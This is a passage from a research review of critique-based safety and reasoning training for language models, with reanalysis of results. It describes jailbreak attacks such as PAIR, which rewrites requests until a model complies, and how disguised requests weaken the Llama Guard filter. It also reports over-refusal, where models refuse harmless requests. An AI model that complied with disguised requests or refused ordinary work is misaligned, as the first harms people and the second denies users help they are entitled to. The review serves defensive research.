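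Unlike CUT, PT-ALIGN has a proper baseline, a model trained on the same harmless answers without the toxic ones. The team also trained models on both the harmless and the toxic answers with two established methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one, and KTO uses a label that marks each answer as good or bad. All the models started from LLaMA2-13B. In the table, the harm score is a classifier's rating of the models' own answers, and lower is better. The other columns show how often a model preferred the better of two ready-made answers.

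| Training | Harm score | Harmlessness questions | Helpfulness questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 74.1% | 81.4% | 78.7% |
| Good-answer SFT | 0.43 | 98.3% | 76.3% | 83.3% |
| DPO | 1.12 | 77.6% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| KTO | 0.44 | 89.7% | 78.0% | 82.8% |
| PT-ALIGN | 0.30 | 98.3% | 81.4% | 86.9% |

Training on good answers alone produced nearly all of the improvement in safety. It lowered the harm score by 1.78, and adding the toxic answers lowered it by a further 0.13. The two models tied on the harmlessness questions.

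Xu, Nan and colleagues put more weight on helpfulness, which fell with good-answer SFT and stayed level with PT-ALIGN. However, the percentages are consistent with a test of only 59 helpfulness questions, which would mean PT-ALIGN got 48 right and good-answer SFT got 45. Across all four categories, the gap is eight questions out of 221, about one standard error.

The team's other experiments make the advantage look fragile. Over all questions, PT-ALIGN scored 83.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1, 83.3% with 0.7 and 82.8% with 1.0, against 83.3% for good-answer SFT. It also scored 82.8% without the rule that skips shared openings. Of the five versions, only the one in the main comparison clearly beat the baseline. If the team chose the weight using these same scores, the result is partly luck.

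AutoDAN, a program that searches for jailbreak prompts, succeeded against PT-ALIGN's model 0.5% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the original model and 5.1% for Meta's own chat version. But the table has no figure for good-answer SFT, so the toxic answers may have contributed little to this result. The team also didn't measure over-refusal. In one of their examples, a user asked the model to fill in the missing flat number in an Elm Street address, and it refused on privacy grounds, though any number would have been a guess.

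### Where the lost probability goes

When training makes "use" less probable, other tokens must become more probable, but the unlikelihood loss doesn't specify which ones. If "use" falls from 0.30 to zero, the loss on that token is the same whether the 0.30 goes to "ask" or to a stray question mark.

In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter model to write summaries and another to reply to online comments. They applied an unlikelihood loss to the words that automatic tools had marked as invented or toxic, and the ordinary loss to the rest. This cut both faults by more than three quarters, but it put a meaningless "??" into 1.1% of the summaries and 5.4% of the replies. Without the ordinary loss, the models wrote only gibberish after a few training steps.

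Their remedy is to specify the whole distribution the model should learn. They set the bad token's probability to zero and scale up the others in proportion. If the bad token "use" had a probability of 0.30 and "ask" had 0.35, "ask" rises to 0.35 / 0.70, or 0.50. With the best version of this method, toxic replies fell from 8.2% to 1.0%, and the "??" appeared no more often than before training. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the method also makes every unmarked alternative more probable, including bad ones. For example, "try" would become more probable even if it was about to introduce another hacking app.

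PT-ALIGN partly avoids the problem. The text before the first word where its two answers differ is identical, so the model learns to write "ask" and avoid "use" in the same place. After that word, the preceding text is different in each answer, and the penalties on the rest of the toxic answer again don't specify what the model should write instead. CUT gives no replacement for any word it penalises.

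The experiments on CUT and PT-ALIGN did not count garbled answers. CUT is unlikely to have garbled many, because it scored high on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the answers. The evidence for PT-ALIGN is weaker because its tests of helpfulness and general ability are all multiple choice, and a harm classifier is unlikely to flag a "??".

CUT's training failed to converge on either task when the team penalised every word of the faulty answers instead of only the marked ones. PT-ALIGN penalises nearly every word and trains smoothly, but its toxic answers share much less with good answers than a sum with one mistake shares with a correct one. It also pairs every toxic answer with a good one.

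### What the words add to a label

In CUT, a judgment is useful because it helps to locate the fault. The model is not trained to write the judgment, so it may never learn to say that the wifi belongs to somebody else. Faults can also be located without judgments. Zhang and colleagues used automatic tools, and a person could underline the wrong words. When the whole answer is bad, as in PT-ALIGN, there is little need to locate specific faults.

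CUT may not need the reasons even for this. Its ablations don't include a version whose critique is only "This answer is wrong". Such a label might also raise the probability of the faulty words, particularly in a model that can find the mistake when told there is one.

The reversed-verdict experiment suggests that a bare label would be less precise than more detailed feedback. When the feedback stated only whether an attempt was right, about 79% of its effect remained after the verdict was reversed, compared with 64% when the feedback also contained the correct answer, so the verdict mattered more when the feedback was more detailed. But the tokens that shifted least were digits, operators and variables, where most arithmetic mistakes occur, so a critique may identify the text around an error more reliably than the error itself.

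Xu, Cai and colleagues also compared CUT with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset that has both scores and written comments. They conclude that judgments have more potential than scores, but admit that differences in format and quality make a fair comparison hard. In their samples, DPO's answers are more polite and CUT's are more specific. When a user wants help with handwriting, the DPO model responds with a question about what to work on, while the CUT model gives ten tips. The two methods also use different losses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using written judgments instead of scores.

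The later *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) keeps CUT's idea of rereading an answer with feedback in the prompt but drops the penalty. The researchers let a model attempt a programming problem, then show it the error message and recompute its probability for every possible token at each point in the same attempt. They train the model to match these probabilities without seeing the feedback, so training specifies which tokens should become more likely as well as which should become less likely. On a set of competition problems, this reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for reinforcement learning from scores. It also beat score-based training, by 70.2% to 66.6%, on science and tool-use tasks where the only "feedback" was a successful attempt at the same question, so a good answer provided some of the benefit of a critique.

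Researchers have since applied this approach to safety, though without critiques of particular answers. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a copy of the model with a safety prompt as the teacher. In *EOPSA* (2026), the teacher's prompt for a harmful request identifies it as harmful and instructs the model to refuse, while the prompt for a harmless request instructs the model not to refuse. Both prompts label the request without describing what was wrong with anything the model wrote.

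## 2025 and 2026: training on critiques alone, in mathematics and agent tasks

Mistake analysis and CUT train on answers as well as critiques, so neither shows what critiques can do alone. In January 2025, Wang, Yue and Chen tested critique fine-tuning (CFT), in which the critique is the only training target. Most of their tests were in mathematics, where a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one and a model can't raise its score by refusing.

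### Fifty thousand critiques by GPT-4o

The questions came from WebInstruct, a dataset collected from educational and quiz websites. About two thirds are mathematics, and the rest range from physics to business. Language models had extracted and tidied the answers, but nobody had checked them. Wang, Yue and Chen took 50,000 questions with their answers and asked GPT-4o to critique each answer briefly and finish with a verdict on whether it was right. One answer about cell division says that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o's critique explains that meiosis produces them, accepts the rest, and concludes that the answer is wrong.

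GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, although the paper also reports an inconsistent error rate of over 50% for them. Because some answers are correct and others are wrong, a model can't guess the verdict without considering the answer, as it could in mistake analysis, where the critiques all condemn the response.

The three baselines also used 50,000 examples each. One was trained on the unchecked answers, one on answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and one on GPT-4o's own answers. The last is the most informative comparison because GPT-4o is the teacher in both cases. It wrote the answers for that baseline and the critiques for the critique-trained model. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

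| Training targets | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Unchecked answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

All three models scored higher when trained on critiques, by 3.5 to 10.4 points over the best baseline. Training the models to review other people's solutions improved their own solutions more than training them to write solutions did.

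The average gives equal weight to tests of very different sizes, including AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CFT's largest lead over training on GPT-4o's answers was 16.6 points, on Minerva-Math. Without that test, its average lead falls from 6.7 points to 4.7. Wang, Yue and Chen also chose which saved version of each model to report by its score on MATH-500, which is one of the tests they report. This slightly inflates every method's results, but there is no obvious reason why it should favour CFT.

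### Length, errors and good answers

Critiques tend to be longer than solutions, so CFT might have scored higher only because it trained on more text. To test this, the team trained on critiques about as long as the SFT answers. This averaged 55.2%, 4.8 points above training on GPT-4o's answers. Length may therefore explain up to two points of the lead, but not the rest.

A critique can also contain a solution. When GPT-4o reviews a student's answer to a quadratic equation, it redoes most of the calculation. A model trained with CFT therefore gets some practice at solving problems, so CFT is not a pure test of learning from criticism. But the model trained on GPT-4o's own answers got that practice more directly and did worse than the CFT model.

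The result depends on the critic. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, the average fell to 52.0%. Wang, Yue and Chen compare this with the 40.4% from training on answers GPT-4o had judged correct, but training on GPT-4o's own answers gave 50.4%, which is 1.6 points lower. A fair test would compare the 52.0% with the result of training on GPT-4o-mini's own solutions.

Even GPT-4o made errors in about 20% of the 50 critiques the team read. In the quadratic example, the student mishandles a factor of five and GPT-4o approves the result. In another case, it rejects a good answer for not being clear enough. CFT evidently still works when a fair number of critiques are wrong, at least if some are too harsh and others too lenient.

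Adding 50,000 good solutions from another dataset, AceMath, to the critiques lowered the average from 57.1% to 54.8%. Training on the critiques first and the solutions afterwards lowered it to 51.6%. The team concludes that the two objectives may conflict. However, training on the AceMath solutions alone gave 49.7%, so adding critiques to them raised the average by about five points, although the mixture also contained twice as many examples. This is the relevant comparison for developers who train for safety, because they need good answers in the data.

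The trained model did not benefit from criticising itself. With the same randomness in sampling, it scored 78.8% on the MATH test when it answered directly and 77.2% when it also checked its work. With a separate checking step and up to eight attempts, it scored 77.9%. On a question about how many pairs can be made from four bowls and four glasses, the model approved an answer of 1 in one attempt and rejected the correct answer, 16, in another. These results fit poorly with the theory behind mistake analysis, in which critique training improves a model's answers by making it a better judge of them.

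### Six hundred critiques of one problem

A follow-up by Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, used a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Ten open models wrote 100 solutions to it, and seven stronger models criticised each one. The team discarded critiques that were wrong or inconsistent and kept 600.

Training on the critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six tests from 27.3% to 42.2%. Training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered it to 22.9%, and training on solutions to the full set of 40,900 problems gave 28.9%. (The text gives 25.6% for the last figure, but the scores in the table average 28.9%.) Part of the gain may come from an unfavourable test of the original model. In another group's more careful evaluation, that model scored 32.2%, which would reduce the improvement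 from 15 points to 10.

A model can't learn competition mathematics from a single problem about a sail, so the critiques must have changed how it uses what it already knew, much as Alpaca seemed to learn a general habit from mistake analysis. Qwen's mathematics models are unusually easy to change in this way. Wang, Nie and colleagues cite a finding that reinforcement learning with random rewards improves these models but not Llama or OLMo. Llama-3.2-3B improved only from 17.5% to 21.7% after training on the 600 critiques. Critiques probably help other models less than the Qwen results alone suggest.

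### Critiques can damage a chat model

CFT started from models with no instruction training. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, tried CFT on LLaMA3.1-8B Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the critiques for 100,000 WebInstruct questions.

The advantage disappeared on five mathematics tests, where the model averaged 41.3% before training, 41.5% after CFT and 43.7% after training on the larger model's answers. CFT also did worse on a second student, S1.1-3B, which scored 38.9% after CFT and 41.7% after training on the teacher's answers. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was a fifth of the one Wang, Yue and Chen had used, but raising it to their value made CFT much worse on LLaMA3.1-8B.

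Kapusuzoglu and colleagues blame what they call format drift. A model used to answering questions now has to write critiques, so its training loss jumps at the start and it loses some of its earlier behavior. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, LLaMA3.1-8B fell from 76.9% to 55.6% after training on the original GPT-4o critiques. Training on the larger Llama's answers left it at 77.5%. CFT had smaller effects on the other tests. Scores on two reasoning tests fell by three to four points, and those for truthfulness and coding barely changed.

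Wang, Yue and Chen reported that CFT raised their model's IFEval score from 26.6% to 33.5%, but the model was already poor at following instructions and so had little ability to lose. The later result matters more for safety, because developers usually want to make a working chat model safer, and training it to write critiques might not preserve any of its original safety training.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues propose Critique-Guided Distillation, which uses critiques as context instead. The student model answers a question, the teacher criticises that answer and writes a better one, and the student trains on the better answer with its own attempt and the critique in the prompt. Users of the finished model supply only the question. The method reached 46.9% on the mathematics tests and kept its IFEval score at 76.1%. It also beat CFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B when both used the same teacher, S1.1-32B.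 The paper's table gives averages of 49.0% for Critique-Guided Distillation and 46.9% for CFT, but CFT's five scores average 42.2%, which makes the lead 6.8 points rather than 2.1.

### Does the wording of the critique matter?

The same team ran a test that has not been done for mistake analysis. They trained on about 10,000 problems and changed only the text of the critiques, keeping the students' attempts and the improved answers the same. Each figure below is the average of three training runs.

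| Critique in the training prompt | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| About the student's actual error | 55.5% | 31.7% |
| The same generic text every time | 54.0% | 26.7% |
| A real critique of another problem | 53.3% | 18.3% |

The right critique did best on both tests and on AIME 2024. Its gains over generic text are small, and five points on AMC is about two questions. But the wrong critique clearly lowered the AMC score, which would not have happened if the model had ignored the text. The experiment supports using specific reasons as context for a good answer, but not as a training target.

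*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) separates two parts of a critique, the quotation of a mistake and the reason it is a mistake. As in the work of Hübotter and colleagues, a copy of the model rereads the student's attempt with feedback in its prompt. The quotation made the copy react at the right place, but the stated reason moved its predictions away from the error. In the wifi example, quoting "VeryEasyHack" would mark the harmful words, and the point about the neighbour's privacy would steer the model away from them.

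Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also found that the mix of correct and incorrect student answers affected performance. They trained five models on 25,000 examples each, varying the proportion of correct answers. The average score was 36.8% when every answer was wrong, 38.6% when every answer was right, and 39.9% with half of each. The differences are modest, but training only on critiques of bad answers, as mistake analysis does, gave the lowest score of the five.

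### Models that reason at length

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on different kinds of text and tested it on AIME 2024.

| Training targets | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Short critiques from the original CFT data | 44.8% |
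| The model's own correct solutions | 57.9% |
| The model's own critiques, with long reasoning | 60.2% |
| Solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 | 59.2% |
| Critiques by DeepSeek-R1, with long reasoning | 60.2% |

Training on short critiques lowered the model's score by nearly 11 points, probably because the model learned to think less before answering. Long critiques helped, so the problem was the style of the short critiques rather than the use of critiques. Training on DeepSeek-R1's critiques scored one point higher than training on its solutions, but on a test of 30 questions that is very weak evidence that critiques work better.

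The comparison between a model's own critiques and its own solutions is more useful because the team repeated it on four models and four tests. Training on critiques gave the higher average every time, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. These gains are smaller than the 6.7 points that Wang, Yue and Chen's best model gained over its strongest baseline. A model that already checks its work as it reasons may have less to gain from being trained to check.

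The team trained only on critiques the model wrote that reached the right conclusion, which they checked against an answer key. Wang, Song and colleagues name the need for a key as a limitation in fields where such answers are scarce. As with the hint in mistake analysis, the judgment in the key comes from outside the model.

### A good verdict and useless advice

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, tested whether a better critic gives more helpful feedback. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques by a stronger model, again keeping only those with correct verdicts. This raised the accuracy of its verdicts on solutions to AIME 2025 problems from 51.8% to 80.6%. They then gave the critic's feedback to the original model and let it try again. It solved 14.4% of the problems without feedback, 14.5% with feedback from the untrained critic and 15.0% with feedback from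 the trained one.

The rise in accuracy may be less impressive than it looks, because some of it could come from the trained critic calling solutions wrong more often. If the test solutions were an ordinary sample of the model's work, about 86% of them were wrong, and a critic that called every solution wrong would have been more accurate than the trained one.

Tang and colleagues also read the critiques and found that many reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, or located an error but offered only vague suggestions. A second critic, built on a reasoning model, had the same problem. Fine-tuning improved its verdicts but made its feedback slightly less helpful. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward the Qwen critic for feedback that led to correct revisions, the revised answers reached 21.2%. This agrees with Akyürek and colleagues' finding that a critic gives better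 advice if its training depends on whether the advice works.

RefCritic shows that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to judge whether an answer is correct while teaching it little about why. A critic trained for safety could likewise learn to call an answer harmful without learning why. RefCritic's result doesn't contradict CFT, which never gives the finished model a critique.

### Critiques against corrected actions

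An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, such as changing a flight booking. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, ran the best-designed comparison of critiques and good answers so far. They let four student models attempt tasks, and a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every step. For each mistake, it wrote a critique and the action that the student should have taken. (One of the four students was Gemma 4 31B itself, which therefore reviewed its own work.)

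The team then trained each student in four ways that differed only in how they treated the mistakes. The table shows the four students' average success on customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Context, after the earlier steps of the task | Target | Airline and retail | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45.0% | 40.7% |
| Nothing more | correct action | 51.1% | 51.3% |
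| Mistake and a request to explain and correct it | correct action | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Mistake and the same request | critique | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mistake and the same request | critique, then correct action | 57.1% | 62.0% |

Including the mistake in the context added little by itself. Replacing the correct action with a critique added five points. Training on critiques gave better results than training on correct actions for every student model in both settings, even though users of the finished agents never ask for a critique.

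All four versions also trained on the students' own correct steps, at a tenth of the weight. The critique-only version therefore trains the students on both good behaviour and critiques of bad behaviour, as mistake analysis does. It still includes some corrections, because an explanation of why an action was wrong often reveals the right one.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Training on critiques with corrections beat training on corrections alone by 8.4 points on average, but the average falls to 5.6 points without one result, a 27-point gain by the small model Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on WebShop. The tests covered only 60 customer-service tasks and 100 shopping requests, though each model tried every one 16 times.

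The reviewer also had access to the reference actions and success criteria, which the students could not see. When the team withheld this information from the reviewer, the three smaller students scored an average of 7.5 points lower on the customer-service tasks. Two of them scored below the version trained on correct actions alone, for which the reviewer still had the information. Critiques from a reviewer that doesn't know the right answer may be worse training data than correct examples from one that does.

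Zeng and colleagues also trained the smaller students to imitate the larger model's complete attempts, which is closer to ordinary good-answer fine-tuning. On WebShop, the students learned to search like the larger model but not when to stop, and success fell below 20%. On the customer-service tasks, imitation beat the full critique method for two of the three students. For those two, an even mixture of the two kinds of data did best, unlike in CFT, where adding good solutions lowered the score.

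### An agent that explains its own attempts

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) removes the stronger reviewer. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, tries to fix a software bug and then writes an account of the attempt, whether or not it succeeded. In the account, the model identifies an important decision, gives the evidence for or against it, and adds a correction if needed. The model trains on this account alone, then makes new attempts and writes new accounts.

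After 20 rounds, the model fixed 49.2% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. Reinforcement learning reached 48.0% after 40 rounds. The difference is six bugs, so explanation seems to have done about as well in much less training time. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the score rose from 23.9% to 26.8% according to the abstract, or 29.0% according to the main text.

Unlike this method, CFT uses critiques that come from a stronger model and stay fixed during training. Light and colleagues tested a version that trained on a fixed set of the model's own attempts and accounts, which is close to CFT without the stronger critic. It reached 48.0%, so fresh accounts may have added a little, but the gap is again only six bugs.

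They also tested whether training a model to explain changes how it acts. They took recorded attempts by the original model, had GPT-6 Astra mark each step as correct or incorrect, and measured whether training had made each step more probable. Training on explanations raised the probability of 32% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 44% and 45%. Training on explanations therefore favored correct steps, even though no term in the loss applied to them. Mistake analysis relies on this transfer from critiquing to acting, which Chen and colleagues never measured directly.

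The content of the explanations also affected the model's behaviour. In one variant, the model had to explain after each success how it could have reached the solution more directly. Its later attempts were about 12% shorter, although nothing in the training penalised length.

The model scored 49.2% with or without being told whether its final solution had passed, presumably because its record of the attempt already included error messages and the results of tests it had run. Zeng and colleagues' reviewer did need outside information, perhaps because a polite but mistaken change to a booking produces no error message. Harmful answers are more like the booking change, since they usually produce no error message either.

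### From wrong sums to harmful answers

These experiments make the results of mistake analysis easier to believe, because they involve different groups, models and tasks, and in several of them a model acted better after learning to explain what was wrong with an action. They also suggest some simple improvements. A safety dataset should probably include critiques that approve of good answers, and it should keep enough ordinary conversation so that a chat model doesn't forget how to answer. If the model reasons at length, the critiques should also reason at length.

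But most of the successful methods relied on a checkable fact about the task. Wang, Song and colleagues filtered critiques with an answer key, Zeng and colleagues' reviewer saw the reference actions, and Light and colleagues' agent ran tests. A request about wifi has no answer key, and Kapusuzoglu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks where correctness is subjective may need another way of producing critiques.

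A written policy is the obvious substitute. The airline agents worked under one, so a critique could name the rule that an action broke, and a developer's rules about harm could serve the same purpose. However, the airline benchmark also compares the final state of the bookings with the correct one, while a safety policy leaves more to judgment. For example, whether a model should explain how to test the strength of a wifi password depends on what the developer permits and perhaps on who is asking, so two sensible critics could disagree.

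Critics' errors would also have different effects in safety training than in mathematics. CFT still worked with a critic that was wrong a fifth of the time, sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient. A critic of harm might be mostly too harsh, condemning anything that mentions hacking. A model that learned such excessive caution would lose points in mathematics, where a refusal is a wrong answer, but gain points on a test made up only of harmful requests.

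Mathematics also differs from safety in a deeper way, because finding a mistake in a calculation takes much of the skill needed to avoid it. A critic who notices that James pays for his beef by the pound has nearly solved the problem. But a harmful answer may contain no mistakes. Instructions for breaking into a network can be clear and correct, and a critic who looks only for errors would approve of them.

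A critic who finds factual errors in a harmful answer could make the model less safe. VeryEasyHack doesn't exist, so a critique that checked only for correctness, as in mathematics, would point that out and might recommend a program that works. Training on that critique would make the model better at breaking into networks. Critique training can make a model safer only if the critic treats the harm itself as the fault, and mistake analysis includes a hint to do so.

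On the other hand, safety may need less new skill than mathematics does. Alpaca could already write refusals but often failed to. The 600 critiques of the sail problem can't have taught the model much mathematics, yet they changed how it used what it already knew. If critiques work mainly by changing habits, the lack of a hard skill to learn shouldn't matter much.

Jailbreaks also exploit a model's habits, and these mathematics and agent tests don't measure resistance to them. The exam questions aren't designed to trick the model into a wrong answer. Mistake analysis was weakest against jailbreaks, and the CFT results don't suggest a way to fix that.

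Zeng and colleagues' design would transfer to safety without much change. A developer could train four models using the same harmful requests and answers: one on refusals alone, one on refusals with the harmful answer in the context, one on critiques, and one on critiques followed by refusals. Testing the models on jailbreaks and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would then show the benefits and drawbacks of training on written reasons.

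## 2025: models that criticise their own draft before answering

Once models wrote out their reasoning before replying, that reasoning could include both a faulty answer and a critique of it. Models could therefore practise criticism while answering, so the skill no longer had to transfer from a separate task.

### Reasoning about the request alone

A simpler approach leaves out the faulty answer and has the model examine only the request. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, call this safety chain-of-thought. They took about 5,000 harmful requests and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in slang, in dialect and with persuasive framing such as role play. Each target text summarises what the user wants, identifies which of eight categories of harm it falls under, explains why, and ends with a refusal. For harmless requests,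 the target contains similar reasoning followed by the model's original answer. In the wifi example, the model would write that the user wants to get into a neighbour's network, name privacy as the category and decline.

The team also trained a version without the reasoning, which is close to good-answer fine-tuning. The table shows attack success averaged over their 26 attacks, which include translations, misspellings, role play and automated searches for jailbreaks.

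| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 12% |
| Refusals without reasoning | 8% | 4% |
| Refusals with reasoning | 2% | 0.5% |

Refusals alone account for most of the improvement. Reasoning helped Llama most when the request was in a less common language. For example, attack success fell from 25% to 3% in Malayalam and from 23% to 2% in Tamil. On Mistral, refusals alone had already reduced the success rate of persuasion attacks to about 1%, so adding reasoning could lower it only slightly further.

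Yang and colleagues tested usefulness with school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and scores fell by less than three points. They did not test harmless prompts that sound harmful. This omission matters because another of their models, trained without harmless examples, refused practically everything. Almost no attacks on that model succeeded, but it scored zero on both usefulness tests.

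Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, using four models that already reasoned at length. They trained each model on 1,000 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and also measured over-refusal. The figures below are averages over the four models.

| Reasoning before the refusal | Attack success | Over-refusal |
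|---|---|---|
| Original models, no safety training | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| None, only a stock refusal | 31.5% | 4.8% |
| Short | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' eight categories | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Long, with instructions to refuse firmly | 5.7% | 7.5% |

Some reasoning was much better than none, but its length hardly mattered. The stock refusal left attack success at 63% on one model but cut it from 60% to 1% on another. This inconsistency may arise because training these models on empty reasoning goes against how they normally work.

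### Adding the faulty draft

Cao and colleagues, who call their method Answer-Then-Check, argue that a jailbreak can hide the harm in a request, but that the harm becomes obvious once the model starts to answer. If a user asks about hacking the wifi on behalf of a novelist, the request is about a character and authentic detail. But a summary of the answer would be that it recommends VeryEasyHack and explains how to use it, which is much easier to recognise as harmful.

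One of their baselines used Llama Guard to filter replies to disguised requests. The disguises came from PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another complies. The team ran PAIR against GPT-4o-mini and gave the resulting prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard judged 65% of the answers unsafe when it was shown them with the original requests. As a filter, it was shown the disguised requests instead, and 54% of the replies were still unsafe after filtering. The disguise therefore made the classifier less accurate even though its input included the whole answer. Answer-Then-Check has the same difficulty, because the disguised request is still in the context when the model checks its draft. A short summary may help by leaving out the story that disguises the request.

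The team built the training data in five steps:

1. They took requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 plain and disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless. They disguised more of them with three automated attacks.
2. An uncensored model answered the harmful requests and an ordinary model answered the harmless ones. Llama Guard kept only unsafe answers to harmful requests and safe answers to harmless ones.
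3. A model condensed each answer into a draft of one to five sentences.
4. Another model wrote the check. For a harmful draft, its prompt named the safety policy that the draft violated and asked why. For a harmless draft, the prompt said that it violated none.
5. The team joined the draft, the check and a final answer into one target text. The final answer is usually a stock refusal if the draft is harmful.

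This produced 80,426 examples, 56% of them harmless. In step 4 the critic receives the verdict, which is like the hint in mistake analysis, but here the data also include checks that approve a draft.

For a request $x$ with draft $s$, check $c$ and final answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(s\mid x)-\log \pi_\theta(c\mid x,s)-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,s,c)$$

where each term is itself a sum over tokens. Cao and colleagues describe no exemption for the draft, so all three terms count. The second term resembles the one that mistake analysis adds to ordinary training. The third trains the model on a good answer with a critique in the context. The first trains it to write the gist of a harmful answer, which mistake analysis never does.

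### What the draft contributes

The main baseline trained on good answers uses all 262,000 WildJailbreak requests, with answers written mostly by GPT-3.5. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attack success is an average over plain harmful requests and seven kinds of attack, and general ability is an average over tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Training | Attack success, Llama Guard | Attack success, HarmBench classifier | Harmless XSTest prompts accepted | General ability |
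|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 34.7% | 93.6% | 61.9% |
| Good-answer SFT | 28.3% | 15.1% | 94.8% | 54.5% |
| STAIR-DPO | 18.0% | 5.4% | 64.0% | 61.4% |
| Answer-Then-Check, SFT | 9.5% | 4.2% | 97.2% | 59.8% |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 57.6% |

Answer-Then-Check made Llama much safer than SFT on good answers did, and the model also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts. Drafting an answer can show that an alarming-sounding request is harmless. For example, when a user asks how to "kill the lights" in a room, the STAIR-DPO model refuses because the phrase might mean damaging them. The Answer-Then-Check model drafts an answer about switches and dimmers, finds nothing wrong with it and helps the user.

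The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Answer-Then-Check data included examples of three attacks used in the test. The team therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only the 63,000 examples that came straight from WildJailbreak. Attack success according to Llama Guard was 24.5%, compared with 35.1% for good-answer SFT and 10.5% for the full method. More than half of the improvement on this model came from the extra attacks in the data, but the rest is still substantial. On TAP, an automated attack absent from all the training data, attack success was 59% with good-answer SFT and 26% with the restricted version. The paper says the restricted version did better on every attack, but on GPTFuzzer, which mutates known jailbreak templates, its attack success according to the HarmBench classifier was 25%, compared with less than 1% for good-answer SFT.

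The more informative comparison is with a model that reasons only about the request. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to reason over safety policies before answering. Cao and colleagues built their own version using the same requests as for Answer-Then-Check, and the same model wrote the safety analyses for both methods. They tested both with the reused PAIR prompts and with PAP, which rewrites requests to make them persuasive.

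| Training | Attack success, PAIR prompts | Attack success, PAP | Harmless XSTest prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-answer SFT | 55.3% | 24.0% | 94.8% |
| Reasoning about the request | 15.3% | 4.5% | 97.2% |
| Draft, then check | 10.2% | 3.2% | 97.2% |

With 313 prompts per attack, the draft's advantage of 5.1 points on PAIR is just under two standard errors, and its advantage of 1.3 points on PAP is less than one. The draft may help a little against PAIR, but reasoning about the request and training on more kinds of attack probably explain nearly all of the difference from good-answer SFT. The draft's contribution might be smaller than measured, because the team had more reason to tune its own method than the competing one.

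The model also learned the procedure from few examples, with 500 working about as well as all 80,000 on a smaller set of attacks. Five hundred drafts can't cover most kinds of harm, so the model probably learned to check its drafts using what it already knew about harm.

### Recovering from flawed reasoning without a critique

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, also put faults into a model's reasoning but gave it no critiques. Their method, RECAP, which first appeared in October 2025, uses reinforcement learning, so the model has no target text to imitate. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

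The method addresses a weakness of reasoning models, which tend to keep reasoning in the direction they start. A 32-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 72% of harmful requests, but only 35% when the team began its reasoning with 200 words from a much less safe model.

RECAP trains models to recover from such starts. For half of the safety prompts, the team inserts up to 500 words of another model's flawed reasoning at the beginning of each attempt. This reasoning favours complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model continues from there, and the reward depends only on its final answer. The training objective excludes the inserted words, so the model isn't trained to write them.

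The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, training weights the tokens of that attempt by

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

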